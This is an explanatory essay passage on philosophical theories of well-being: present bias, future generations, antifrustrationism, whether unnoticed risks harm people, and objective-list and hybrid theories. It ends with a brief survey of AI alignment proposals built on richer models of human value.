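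where v is the value of what happens in each period, δ is an ordinary discount for delay, and β is a further reduction that applies equally to everything that is not happening now. If β is 1, the person has no present bias.

Suppose that β is one half, δ is 1, and Leo has a leaking roof. Mending it would take a weekend of work, which he rates as 6 units of misery, and would spare him 10 units next winter. A month beforehand, both are in the future, so he halves both, compares 3 with 5, and plans to mend the roof. When the weekend comes, he halves only the winter's misery, compares 6 with 5, and puts the work off, though in the winter he will wish he had done it.

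In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed judging such a person's welfare by long-run utility, which is the first period's formula with β set to 1. By this criterion Leo should mend the roof, because 10 is more than 6.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the long-run criterion can fail to reflect a preference that none of a person's successive selves opposes. Suppose someone has no present bias and δ is 1. The first plan gives her 6 units this year and 4 next year, and the second gives her 4 this year and 6 next year. This year's self is indifferent, since both plans add up to 10. Next year's self, if she does not care about the past, prefers the second plan, and all later selves are indifferent. No self prefers the first plan, but the long-run criterion ranks the two as equal.

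This conflict is milder than one in which every self prefers a plan that the criterion ranks lower. It also disappears if the person has any present bias. When β is below 1 and the selves do not care about the past, long-run utility equals a weighted sum of the selves' own utilities. The weights are 1 for the first self, δ(1 − β) for the second, δ²(1 − β)² for the third, and so on. Because all the weights are positive, a plan that one self prefers and no self opposes always scores higher. The criterion therefore works as intended for people like Leo, who have a present bias.

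Peitler and Schlag prefer to add up the selves' utilities directly, after dividing each by the most that self could get from the available resources. Their method gives more weight to later periods, because earlier selves get utility from what comes later, while later selves get none from what is past. They leave open whether people are indifferent to their pasts, but Helen does care about hers.

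The long-run criterion removes β but keeps δ, so it still gives less weight to distant harms. The choice of this criterion also has to be defended on grounds other than the person's wants, since on the day of the repair Leo wants to stay indoors. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) argues that measuring people's brains would not settle the matter either. A scan might help to show when a craving is driving someone's choices, but whether to treat those choices as mistakes depends on what makes a person better off.

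### People who do not exist yet

Even a perfect rule for balancing one person's wants over a lifetime stops when that person dies. Suppose that everyone on Earth dies painlessly tonight while asleep. In a second case, a government buries toxic waste that will leak in 150 years and make the people living nearby ill. What a preference theory implies about these cases depends on whose wants it counts:

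| Whose wants count? | Everyone dies painlessly tonight | The waste leaks in 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only those of people alive now | Bad for them, but the loss of later generations adds nothing | Bad only to the extent that people alive now care |
| Those of whoever will exist, and new satisfied wants are a gain | Bad for people alive now, and a far greater loss if later lives would go well | As bad as a similar leak today |
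| Those of whoever will exist, but new satisfied wants add nothing | Good overall if later people would have enough frustrated wants | As bad as a similar leak today |

Even if only the wants of people alive now count, killing them can still be wrong, because they want to go on living and killing them frustrates that want. Tomasik notes that Peter Singer gave this explanation of why it is wrong to kill people who never realise what is happening.

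This approach does much worse with the waste. Suppose a bystander knows that someone else is going to hypnotise the woman in Dietz's example into wanting *The Song of Roland*, and he orders her a copy now so that it arrives in time. He seems to benefit her, although she doesn't yet want it when he orders it. An official who knows that people will be living near the dump in 150 years is in a similar position. Those people will want to be healthy, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the official has to act before they are born.

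Dietz considers leaving out only those wants whose existence depends on the choice someone is making, a rule that fits the bystander case. Dietz is discussing wants within one life, but we can extend the rule to generations. If people will live near the dump whatever the official does, their wants count. If she were deciding whether humanity should continue, later people's wants would depend on her decision, so they would not count in favour of survival. But over 150 years almost any large public project affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so the rule might also exclude most of the leak's victims. Dietz also points out that the rule makes a person's well-being depend on who is judging it. The hypnotist would have to say that he did not benefit the woman by making her want the book, while the bystander could say that the hypnotist did benefit her.

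If the preferences of everyone who will ever exist count, and each satisfied preference adds value, then the leak matters as much as it would if it happened today, and extinction is a catastrophe. But the same theory also gives us a reason to create as many easily satisfied preferences as possible.

### Antifrustrationism

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference, other things being equal. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, creating a new preference and satisfying it is not a gain. Dietz repeats one of his examples, in which we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour.

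Singer has compared this view to a ledger in which a new want is a debt and satisfying it only clears the debt. On Fehige's view, a want of strength 20 contributes 0 if it is satisfied and −20 if it is not. Once somebody has the want, we have a reason to satisfy it, since that raises the score from −20 to 0, but we have no reason to create it.

The highest possible score is therefore zero, the same as for someone who never exists. A life in which every wish but one came true would be worse than no life. Fehige accepts this, but Dietz expects that most people will not, and adds that those who dislike the idea of creating wants are not usually so pessimistic about life.

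On this view, the death of everyone tonight would frustrate a great many wants, but it would also prevent all the frustration that later generations would suffer. Suppose that dying tonight adds 100 units of frustration for each person alive, and that each later person would have 10 units over a lifetime. If every generation is the same size, extinction would be better on this view if it prevented more than ten later generations. Later people will also die, most of them unwillingly, so 10 units may be too low.

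Antifrustrationists can still take many long-term dangers seriously. The people near the dump will want to be well, so their illness will count in full. A war that left millions of people alive in misery would count too. But if a planner could reduce either the risk of such a war or the risk of a quick and painless end to humanity, antifrustrationism usually implies that she should reduce the risk of war.

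Ninian Smart made a similar argument about suffering in 1958, objecting that anyone who aims only to minimise suffering should welcome a weapon that would kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. Mogensen (2023) replies in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that such a weapon would leave other animals suffering, so the argument works only if the weapon kills every creature that can be well or badly off. Antifrustrationists can make the same reply, because animals also have wants that would go on being frustrated.

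### Can new lives be neutral?

Some philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry to avoid both Fehige's pessimism and a duty to create happy people. On this view, adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding one worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

The asymmetry also seems to favour extinction. As Nils Holtug argued in 2004, if humanity continues, some of the people born will be miserable. Their misery would count against having children, but the happiness of everyone else born would not count in favour. Mogensen answers that this argument assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, which defenders of the asymmetry have good reason to deny.

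Suppose Iris has a well-being of 5 and Tom does not exist. Adding Tom at a level of 1 makes the world no worse, because his life is worth living. A world with both of them at 4 is better than one with Iris at 5 and Tom at 1, since it contains more well-being and divides it equally. So the world with both at 4 cannot be worse than the world with Iris alone at 5. Tom's good life has offset Iris's loss, even though his existence was supposed to be neutral.

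Adding a good life can cancel a gain in the same way. A world with Iris and Tom both at 5 is no better than one with Iris alone at 5, because it only adds Tom. But it is better than a world with Iris at 6 and Tom at 1. So the world with Iris at 6 and Tom at 1 cannot be better than the one with Iris alone at 5, even though Iris is better off in it.

So the asymmetry makes it hard to show that extinction would be bad, though it does not imply that extinction would be good. Survival would benefit everyone already alive, but the new lives that followed might cancel that benefit, even if all of them were well worth living. Jeff McMahan has argued against the asymmetry, and Roberts (2025) replies in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that his two most compelling arguments fall short. Someone who is sure that extinction would be terrible may still prefer a theory that directly implies it.

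### How much does it help that people want humanity to continue?

A theory that counts only the preferences of people alive now can still treat extinction as bad, because most of them want humanity to survive. Extinction would frustrate that preference even if it happened after they died. But how much this protects the future depends on how strongly they hold that preference. Tomasik quotes Adam Smith's remark that a man who was going to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would snore soundly through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen.

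Suppose that each person has a preference of strength 5 for humanity to survive the next two centuries, and a preference of strength 1 to avoid a small new tax. If the tax would reduce the risk of extinction in the second century by one percentage point, it would do 0.05 units of good per person by the first preference and 1 unit of harm by the second. Under the theory, the tax should be rejected, whether a thousand people or a trillion would have lived afterwards.

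Many preference theorists cannot count even this much towards anyone's well-being. Parfit's restriction to wants about one's own life would leave out most people's hopes for humanity. On Heathwood's belief-based version, a woman benefits from believing that humanity will go on, but nothing that happens after her death can affect how good her life was. If a lie convinced her that humanity would go on, she would therefore benefit as much as if it were true. Choo also thinks that events after people's deaths cannot benefit them. Bruckner's view, by contrast, lets a woman benefit today from humanity's survival in 2200.

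Choo's principles also raise doubt about whether painless death is a harm. If harms follow the same timing rule as benefits, a man who dies in his sleep is not harmed when his wish to be alive next year goes unfulfilled, because by then he will have no wishes. A theorist can reply that death deprives him of the satisfied wants he would have had. This also explains why death is bad for a newborn, who has no plans. But antifrustrationists cannot give this reply, because they hold that creating and satisfying a new want is no gain. If they accept Choo's timing rule for harms, they have to say that nobody would be worse off if everyone died painlessly tonight.

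A utilitarian could instead count people's wants without claiming that satisfying them benefits anyone. Tomasik imagines that you alone hear a dying man ask for his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, some of the money will come to you and you can give it to important charities. Tomasik would want his own wishes about the world to be carried out after his death, so he leans towards respecting other people's, though he is not certain. Choo also thinks the wishes of the dead may matter for some reason other than their well-being, and mentions Dale Dorsey's suggestion that the reason is friendship.

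Counting the preferences of the dead would strengthen the case for human survival, since billions of them presumably hoped that their descendants would flourish. But many of them also wanted those descendants to keep to their religion or stay on the family farm, and most of the descendants now want something else. A theorist who counts the first hope has to count these other wishes too, or explain why they should not count.

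## Does a danger that nobody notices and that never strikes make a life worse?

A man who dies in his sleep loses the years he would have had, even if he never knows it. A danger that never strikes takes nothing from the people it threatens, and it doesn't frighten them if they don't know about it. Yet many people feel that a town below a cracked dam is worse off than one below a sound dam, even if the cracked dam holds until the town replaces it.

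Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, tests this feeling with three women whose lives go equally well until they are thirty, when each has a heart scan. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect but is told she is healthy because of a laboratory mix-up, and nobody ever discovers the mistake. Carol is healthy and knows it. Ava and Bao both survive the next ten years, though each had only about a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of surviving the defect that long. All three women make the same choices and have the same successes and failures until they die in a car accident at forty.

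At thirty, anyone would rather be Carol than Bao. Herington compares the two lives once they are over and we know that the defect did nothing, and he concludes that Bao's life was as good as Carol's. In 2017, however, he had argued that the mere risk of climate-related harm was itself a harm.

### Being safe, believing it and feeling it

Herington defines how secure a good is for someone as the probability that she will have at least that good. This can be the real chance, which depends on the state of the world at the time, or the believed chance, which is the probability she assigns. He distinguishes both from the feeling of safety, a calm freedom from anxiety. A person with an anxiety disorder may believe that she is safe and still be afraid. An undocumented migrant who takes medication for anxiety may feel calm while believing that he could lose his job and home at any time.

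Bao's real chance of living to forty was low, but she believed it was high and felt safe. This description assumes that her future was still open. If the laws of nature had already determined that she would reach forty, her real chance was 100 percent all along.

Herington also leaves out risks that people impose on one another. Secretly pointing a gun at someone may wrong him even if the gun doesn't fire, and our disapproval of the act could affect our judgement of how well his life went.

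For a hedonist, only Ava can be worse off, and only if knowing about the defect makes her life less pleasant. Bentham thought that the pain of anticipating a loss could be as bad as the loss itself. People enjoy being frightened by horror films, but Herington replies that this fear is brief and little is at stake. People whose basic needs are always at risk do not describe their fear as exhilarating.

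This account may seem to treat a false sense of security as good, even though it can lead people into danger. Herington answers that feeling safe can be good for someone now and still lead to harm later. He thinks it is best to have accurate beliefs and stay calm. Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, is less sure that calm is best, because fear makes people alert, and someone who isn't afraid of a robber may be slow to run away. A hedonist can accept both points and add up the effects over time. None of this makes Bao's life worse than Carol's, because Bao's ignorance did her no harm.

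### Is an unwanted risk a harm?

A preference theorist may be able to say that Bao was worse off. People rarely regret buying insurance they never need to claim on, which suggests that they want to be free of risk. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people prefer a lower chance of harm to a higher one, so exposing them to a risk sets back their interests even if the harm never happens. If Bao wanted to be free of heart defects with a strength of 10, the formula for W subtracts 10 from her score.

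Herington thinks this argument fails whether we count people's actual wants or their informed ones. He objects that if we count actual wants, people can benefit from getting things they want only by mistake, such as a glass of awful sherry they take for chardonnay. He also doubts that people benefit when a want comes true without their knowledge, as Parfit did about the stranger who recovers.

Heathwood's version of the theory avoids the sherry objection by counting only what people want for its own sake. But this restriction also removes most of the support for Finkelstein's argument. Most people want a healthy heart because they don't want to die of heart disease. Bao did not die of heart disease, so she got what she wanted.

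Some people may want to be safe for its own sake, and Herington's objection is weaker in their case. If Bao wanted safety in this way, a preference theorist who thinks the businessman's life went worse because of an affair he never discovered should accept that the defect made her life somewhat worse, even though she didn't know about it. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but calls it widely unpopular. On Heathwood's belief-based theory, by contrast, Bao gains as much as Carol from believing that she is safe.

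The answer is different if utility depends on informed preferences. If Bao had known everything, she would have known that the defect would never affect her, and she would have had little reason to want it gone. A defender of Finkelstein could limit the information to what the defect was and how often it kills. Bao would then want it gone, but only because she did not know that it would never affect her, and theorists introduced informed preferences to remove the effects of ignorance.

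It is also unclear when a risk does its harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines that Beth has built a machine that will draw one of twenty lottery balls and shoot Adam, who knows nothing about it, if the ball is number 13. Before Beth starts the machine there is no risk, and once it has drawn a ball Adam is either shot or safe, so the risk would have to harm him while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, which Rowe takes to show that the risk does not harm him.

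Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that the real chance of an event is the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction was possible, the chance that the machine would shoot Adam was zero and he was never at risk. If not, the guardian might well pay. On this view, a chance depends on facts about the world, as a temperature does, so it could affect someone's interest in safety without anyone noticing.

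According to this reply, risk is real enough to do harm, but the reply does not show that risk harms someone who escapes. The guardian would pay while the balls were tumbling because Adam might be shot. It is hard to see why she would pay to erase the risk after he had walked home unhurt, even if she somehow could. It would also be odd if how well Bao's life went depended on how accurately anyone could possibly have predicted heart failure.

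### Friendship and planning

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. People who care for you now but would stop if you were poor are not your friends, however kind they are. Someone might similarly argue that Bao did not fully have the good things in her life because she could so easily have lost them.

Herington replies that what would happen if things were different now is not the same as what is likely to happen later. A man whose fortune is perfectly safe can rely on the attention of people who would drop him if he were poor, but they aren't his friends. And Bao's friends may be devoted to her even though her heart could stop tomorrow.

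Pettit also applies the idea to only a few goods, such as love, respect and honesty, and he values them because they protect people from the arbitrary will of others. So on his account, an unnoticed danger might make someone's life worse if the danger is another person's power over them. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim may lack something valuable even if he never does. Pettit's reasoning doesn't apply to a heart defect or a crack in a dam.

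Another philosopher, Stephen John, thinks that being able to make reasonable plans is part of well-being, and he argues that people need real safety to make them. Anyone who makes a plan assumes they will live to carry it out. If a plan is reasonable only when the beliefs behind it are likely to be true, Bao could not make a reasonable ten-year plan.

Herington answers by comparing two new lives. Ava has the defect. Dina believes she has it too, although she is healthy and has plenty of evidence of that. Both make only short, cursory plans, achieve very little and die at the same age. John's view implies that Dina was better off because her heart was sound, but this did not help her to plan. Bao, who thought she was healthy, could plan as well as Carol. Planning may be good in itself because it lets people understand their own actions, because they cannot achieve something without planning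 it, or because it connects the earlier and later parts of a life. Bao had all these benefits. Herington concludes that believing one is safe contributes directly to well-being, as feeling safe does.

His claim about belief is doubtful. Daemen objects that plans can be conditional. Ava can rationally plan to open a restaurant if she is still alive at 35, as long as she isn't certain that she will be dead by then. And in the original story, Ava made the same choices as Carol and had the same successes, so her belief evidently didn't stop her from planning. If it made her life worse, it probably did so by frightening her.

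### Security as part of a flourishing life

Daemen, who favours an objective list theory of well-being, treats security as part of human flourishing. In her view, a person is fully secure when she is in fact guaranteed some good, believes that she will have it, and is not afraid. Daemen agrees with Herington that the guarantee alone adds nothing to present well-being. Someone who is guaranteed to keep her house benefits from living in it later, but the guarantee itself does not make her better off today.

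She argues, however, that belief and calm bring their full benefit only when they fit the facts. Someone who is sure she will stay healthy can save money by not buying health insurance, but she may regret it if she falls ill. Daemen also suggests that a true belief about one's future is worth more in itself than a false one, just as a real friendship is worth more than an apparent one. In *Just to be sure?*, Daemen (2024) includes this fit in the definition of security, so a belief or an absence of fear counts towards security only if it is appropriate.

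On this view, Bao's confidence was worth less than Carol's. But Bao lacked knowledge of her own heart, and so did Dina, who was in no danger. We can therefore agree that ignorance made Bao's life worse without accepting that the risk did.

More security is not always better. Daemen points out that people enjoy some surprises and even some fears. She was happy sharing a house with twelve other students, but being bound to stay there after she graduated would have been bad for her.

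### Why the danger still matters to a decision

Even if the defect did not make Bao's life worse, the expected-value rule gives a reason to treat it, just as it gave the engineer a reason to mend the dam.

Suppose that each year Bao completes is worth 10 units to her. Without the defect, she could expect 100 units over the next ten years. With it, her expected total is

10 × (0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 23

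An operation certain to cure Bao would have caused her 15 units of pain but raised her expected total from 23 to 85, so a surgeon who knew about the defect should have offered it. But Bao lived through all ten years without the operation and got 100 units, so it would have made her life 15 units worse. The surgeon would still have been right to operate, because nobody could have known that she would be so lucky.

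Decision-makers seldom know the real chance and must estimate it from their evidence. Bao's doctors had a clean report, so they had no reason to operate. But the laboratory had reason to check for mix-ups, since it could foresee that some patients would have dangerous conditions.

By the same reasoning, a utilitarian can say that playing Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate is wrong because it might kill her, without claiming that it harms her if the gun doesn't fire.

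### Counting the same danger twice

One could also define well-being so that being in danger is a harm in itself. Suppose the cracked dam has a 1 percent chance of bursting this year, and a flood would lower each resident's well-being by 100 units. The expected loss is 1 unit each, so it is worth sacrificing up to 1 unit each to prevent it. If living with the risk also lowers each resident's well-being by 1 unit, repairing the dam seems to be worth 2 units each. The town might then accept a repair that lowered each resident's well-being by 1.5 units, although it reduced expected flood losses by only 1 unit each.

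A defender who replies that the flood and the risk are separate harms, and that both should count, has to explain what is bad about the risk apart from the flood. Fear would be a separate harm, and a utilitarian should count it, but nobody in the town is afraid. If the risk is bad because people don't want to drown, the expected loss already includes that. A definition that gave happiness less weight because it might not last would have the same problem.

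Counting risk as a harm also gives strange results when the danger does strike. Suppose lightning injures two neighbours equally badly, lowering each one's welfare by 100 units, but one had a 50 percent chance of being struck and the other a 25 percent chance. If we add 50 units for the first neighbour's risk and 25 for the second's, their losses are 150 and 125, though most people would say they were harmed equally.

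Finkelstein suggests that when the harm occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so each neighbour loses 100. She would need to explain why a risk stops being bad in itself just when it leads to an injury. Her suggestion also makes almost no difference to the dam. In the 99 percent of cases where it holds, each resident still loses 1 unit for having been at risk, so the expected loss is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

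The size of the extra harm is also hard to determine. One common measure of a person's risk is how often similar people come to harm, which depends on who counts as similar. Bao's yearly risk was 30 percent if she is grouped with people who had the defect, and presumably much lower if she is grouped with all women of her age. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators have no moral basis for relying on risk in this sense and should stop doing so. They could still count the deaths they expect a rule to prevent.

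## Do lists of goods and mixed definitions escape both problems?

Objective-list theories, such as the one Daemen favours, seem well suited to dealing with wireheading, because on these theories what is good doesn't depend on what people want or enjoy. A lonely woman would still have no friends if an electrode made her feel loved, or if her desires changed so that she no longer minded being alone.

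*The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) lists six goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Nora's electrode supplies none of them. If she gave up her friends and her work for the glow, her life became worse in at least two ways, even though she knew all the facts and has never regretted it. Polly also does badly, because her friends were simulated and she never went to Japan.

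Changing people's wants doesn't change what is on the list. The villager who has learned to like pond water is still ill, and Arneson would still lose his family and his philosophy if he took his pill. A list can also explain why it is better to teach a child to love reading than to love obedience, since reading leads her to knowledge, which is good for her whether or not she wants it. Satisfying some wants doesn't benefit people. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* mentions, for example, people who want, for its own sake, to have a saucer of mud or to turn on as many radios as possible.

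But many lists include pleasure, so they may still rank Nora's life with the electrode above an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary life contains 10 units each of friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, and Nora's contains 100 units of pleasure and nothing else. If we add up the goods, the ordinary life scores 40 and Nora's scores 100. To avoid this, a list theorist must limit how much pleasure can contribute, or leave it out. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because it seldom gives lasting satisfaction. Leaving it out keeps Nora's score low, but it is hard to believe that the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold evening is not in itself good for anyone.

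### What people are able to do

Sen and Nussbaum's proposal to look at what people are able to do and be is called the capability approach. A "functioning" is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a "capability" is a real opportunity to achieve it. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. The villager has no opportunity to drink clean water, so she is deprived however contented she has become.

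The approach is less clearly opposed to wireheading. If Nora can switch off the current and go back to her friends whenever she likes, she may have as many opportunities as before. The woman with the thalamic electrode had lost some of hers because she could not leave the device alone. So capabilities give us a reason to object when a device traps its user, but not when someone freely chooses it and remains free to stop. To say that Nora has chosen badly, we have to consider the goods she actually has.

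### Who writes the list, and who weighs the items?

Parfit suggested that the list of bad things might include aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly. If so, someone who loves an ugly garden ornament is worse off for enjoying it. Few people would accept this. Theorists also disagree about whether religion, play and virtue are good for a person.

These disagreements affect the results. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scored the advice and knowledge of 28 language models on seven aspects of a good life. Six came from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs a research programme on flourishing at Harvard. The seventh was faith and spirituality, though VanderWeele regards a religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main parts. The best model scored 43 out of 100 for faith and 72 overall. Its overall score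 would have been 78 without faith.

Reichlin offers a test for what belongs on the list. Most people must want the thing most of the time, and most who get it must welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand. It must give lasting satisfaction. People who have it without noticing its value must be able to learn to appreciate it, and they must miss it badly if they lose it. Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades. Health passes, although healthy people seldom think about it, because they miss it badly when they lose it.

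This test gives sensible answers for people as they are now, but it relies on reactions that someone could change. If a government gave everybody an electrode that kept them contented for life, most people might want the current, find it lastingly satisfying and miss it if it stopped. Reichlin can reply that wants are only evidence of what is good, and that the goods suit human beings because of what we are like. But the electrodes would have made our wants poor evidence, so we would need some other way to find out what suits us.

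Even if we agree on a list, we still need a way to compare a scholar with few friends to a sociable man who has achieved little. Reichlin sets no fixed ranking and lets different people give the items different priorities. This makes the theory less high-handed, but utilitarians need to compare lives to add up well-being. If each person's own priorities supply the weights, an official could raise the villager's score by persuading her to care less about health and more about friendship, which she already has. Preference manipulation would be possible again, though it could only change how people prioritize the goods on the list.

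### Must a person's good appeal to that person?

Railton claims that people's good must be something they could find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. This is now often called the resonance requirement. A simple list of goods seems to violate it, because the list would count Henry's unwanted knowledge of insects as good for him, and friendship as good for a hermit who has thought hard about it and still doesn't want any.

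One reply is that many of the goods already involve caring about something; nobody can be a friend, for example, without wanting the other person to do well. But Reichlin points out that someone can want a friend to do well without ever having wanted friendship, and knowledge doesn't require even that much concern. He prefers to say that most reasonable people would come to value each good if they experienced it. A shy man who is talked into making friends often finds that his life is better for it. A hermit might not, and Reichlin accepts that some people will go on feeling that the theory ignores what matters to them, but he thinks something can be good even if they are indifferent to it.

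The requirement may also be too strict if it applies to every benefit. Someone who loves learning might read an encyclopedia entry while she has the flu and feel nothing about it. We can still think the knowledge is good for her in a way it isn't for Henry, because she cares about knowledge in general. A weaker requirement, that the person care about that kind of good in general, would still exclude Henry's insects.

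Other theories also have trouble with alienation. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, describes someone who finds the prospect of pleasure from opiates or brain stimulation repugnant and frightening. Hedonism implies that such pleasure would still benefit her. Raibley adds that a diner's desire for the waiter to bring ketchup can be more intense than anything he feels about his long-term goals, so theories that weigh desires by intensity also fail to track what people care about. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow people to be alienated from their own well-being. If Alwood is right, the hermit case is a problem for list theories but not a reason to prefer other theories.

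Raibley's own solution defines well-being by a person's values, the standards by which she runs her life. A person does well to the extent that she has values, acts on them successfully, and keeps the physical and mental abilities that make her success more than luck. This definition would protect the woman who dreads the electrode. It is less clear that it would count Nora as doing badly, since she might value the glow and be very good at securing it.

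### Does a list take account of the cracked dam?

A few items on these lists are relevant to danger. The people below the dam lack knowledge of the crack, and if they are proud of having built a sound dam, they have achieved less than they think. Reichlin also says that disease can make people worse off before they notice it, by reducing their chances of good experiences, so he might disagree with Herington about Bao. A weak heart also seems to make Bao somewhat worse off on Raibley's theory, because her success depended partly on luck. Neither view extends easily to the dam, which is not part of anyone's body or abilities.

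VanderWeele's list comes closest to having an item for future danger. One version adds financial and material stability, which may show whether people can go on flourishing. But it measures stability by how much people worry about meeting their monthly expenses and about safety, food and housing. The townspeople don't know about the crack, so they would report no worries. VanderWeele also counts stability as a means of keeping other goods rather than an end in itself. Counting it as an end as well would risk counting the harm from the same flood twice.

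A list theorist therefore has to deal with the dam as a hedonist does, through the expected-value rule and a low discount rate. But lists have one advantage over preferences when the danger is far off. An official deciding where to bury toxic waste doesn't know what people will want in 150 years, and perhaps someone will have taught them not to mind being ill. If health is good for people whatever they want, she can try to protect it without knowing their preferences. A list theorist can also regard a good life as a gain, rather than just the avoidance of frustrated preferences, so the theory doesn't suggest, as antifrustrationism does, that it would be better if nobody were born. This doesn't settle whether adding good lives makes the world better.

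### Goods that count only when people enjoy them

Parfit ended his discussion by suggesting that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have seen half the truth. Pleasure and knowledge, for example, might each be worth little alone and a great deal together. Hedonists argue that all the value lies in the pleasure, because knowledge or love would be worth nothing to someone who took no pleasure in it and had no wish for it to continue. Parfit objects that they treat the value of a whole as the sum of the values of its parts.

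Kagan proposes that people are well off when they have objective goods in their lives and enjoy having them. Robert Adams speaks of enjoying the excellent, and Joseph Raz of succeeding in worthwhile goals. As Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories*, these views hold that something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and the person enjoys it, wants it or pursues it. They differ from a list that includes pleasure as one of its items, because neither condition is enough without the other.

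Requiring both gives attractive answers to most of the earlier cases. Henry doesn't benefit from his insects, because he doesn't care about them. Nora enjoys the glow, but it isn't friendship, knowledge or anything else of independent worth. After taking the pill, Arneson would enjoy his mindless work, but the work would still not be worth doing. Richard Kraut imagines a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. On Kraut's view, the man gains nothing by succeeding, however much he wants to.

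The enjoyment need not come at the same time as the good. Adams describes a woman who swims the English Channel, cold and anxious for most of the way, and enjoys it afterwards. The case is harder if she takes no pleasure in the swim until thirty years later.

Hooker's main objection is that each half of the mixed view seems to benefit people even without the other. He imagines Ajay, who is already pursuing worthwhile goals with some success when he discovers a drink that he can savour every night before bed. The drink achieves nothing, but it surely makes his life a little better. Hooker also thinks that an achievement can benefit someone who doesn't enjoy it. Woodard replies that defenders of the mixed view can deny that unenjoyed achievements are a benefit, as hedonists do, and are no worse off than hedonists. That seems fair, but it doesn't help with Ajay's drink, because hedonists can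 count his enjoyment of it as a benefit.

Pain makes the difficulty worse. A migraine is bad for the person who has it even though it isn't about anything. This is a problem for the view that pleasure benefits people only when they take it in something good, because we might then expect pain to harm them only when it is about something bad. A theorist can count all pain and only some pleasure, but then needs to explain why the two differ.

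Mixed views of this kind also have the problem of who writes the list. The list's author has less power, because an item benefits only people who enjoy it, but the author still decides which enjoyments count.

### Combining happiness with satisfied wants

One can avoid writing a list by combining two things that people report for themselves. Suppose that a life's score is

log(happiness) + log(satisfaction)

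where satisfaction measures how far the person gets what he or she wants. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so log 100 is 2, log 10 is 1 and log 0.1 is −1. The following table applies the formula to three lives with invented numbers, and compares it with simply adding happiness and satisfaction.

| Life | Happiness | Satisfaction | Simple sum | Sum of logarithms |
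|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wireheaded, wants unchanged | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Wireheaded, wants altered to match | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Simple addition favours the electrode even for someone who wants other things. Adding logarithms instead reverses this, because a tenfold gain in happiness adds only 1 point while a hundredfold loss of satisfaction subtracts 2. But if the current raised happiness to 1,000, the second life would score 3 − 1 = 2 and tie with the ordinary one, and with a stronger current it would score higher.

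The formula fails completely once someone also alters the person's wants. If the person is made to want only the current, satisfaction rises from 0.1 to 100, which adds 3 points, so the third life scores twice as high as the ordinary one. A planner using the formula would have a reason to combine the electrode with preference manipulation. Nora would get the top score without manipulation, because she already wants the glow.

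Adding a third term for real friendships would help. If the ordinary life scores 10 for friendship and the altered life scores 0.01, their totals are 3 and 2, but if the altered life scores 0.1, the totals are equal. The defence therefore depends on an item from an objective list and on someone's choice of scale for it.

Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean for much the same reason, so that a high score in one area can't hide a low score in another. (The geometric mean of seven scores is the seventh root of their product, and it ranks options in the same order as the sum of the scores' logarithms.) But a zero in any area makes the overall score zero. If we used this rule to score people's lives, a contented atheist with a zero for faith would get zero overall. Logarithms are also undefined for zero and negative numbers, so the two-part formula cannot score a life that contains more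 misery than happiness. And a crack in the dam changes the formula's result only if it changes one of the two parts.

### Richer models of value in AI

Recent work on AI faces the same choice between trusting people's preferences and deciding for them what is good. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a ranking of preferences doesn't separate values from impulses, social pressure and addiction, or record why people prefer what they do. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. In one project they describe, an interviewer asked people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who first wanted it to quote the Bible at her later mentioned chances to talk to a trusted mentor.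 Participants also judged which values were wiser to follow, and 89 percent of them thought the process and its result fair. Edelman and colleagues also mention an account by London and Heidari that uses capabilities to separate trivial help from help with a person's life plans. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtues together, in ways that users choose for themselves. These proposals add reasons and context that the logarithmic formula lacks, but Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and ask how anyone could reliably tell moral help from subtle manipulation. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open who may define flourishing, and when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of his long-term good.
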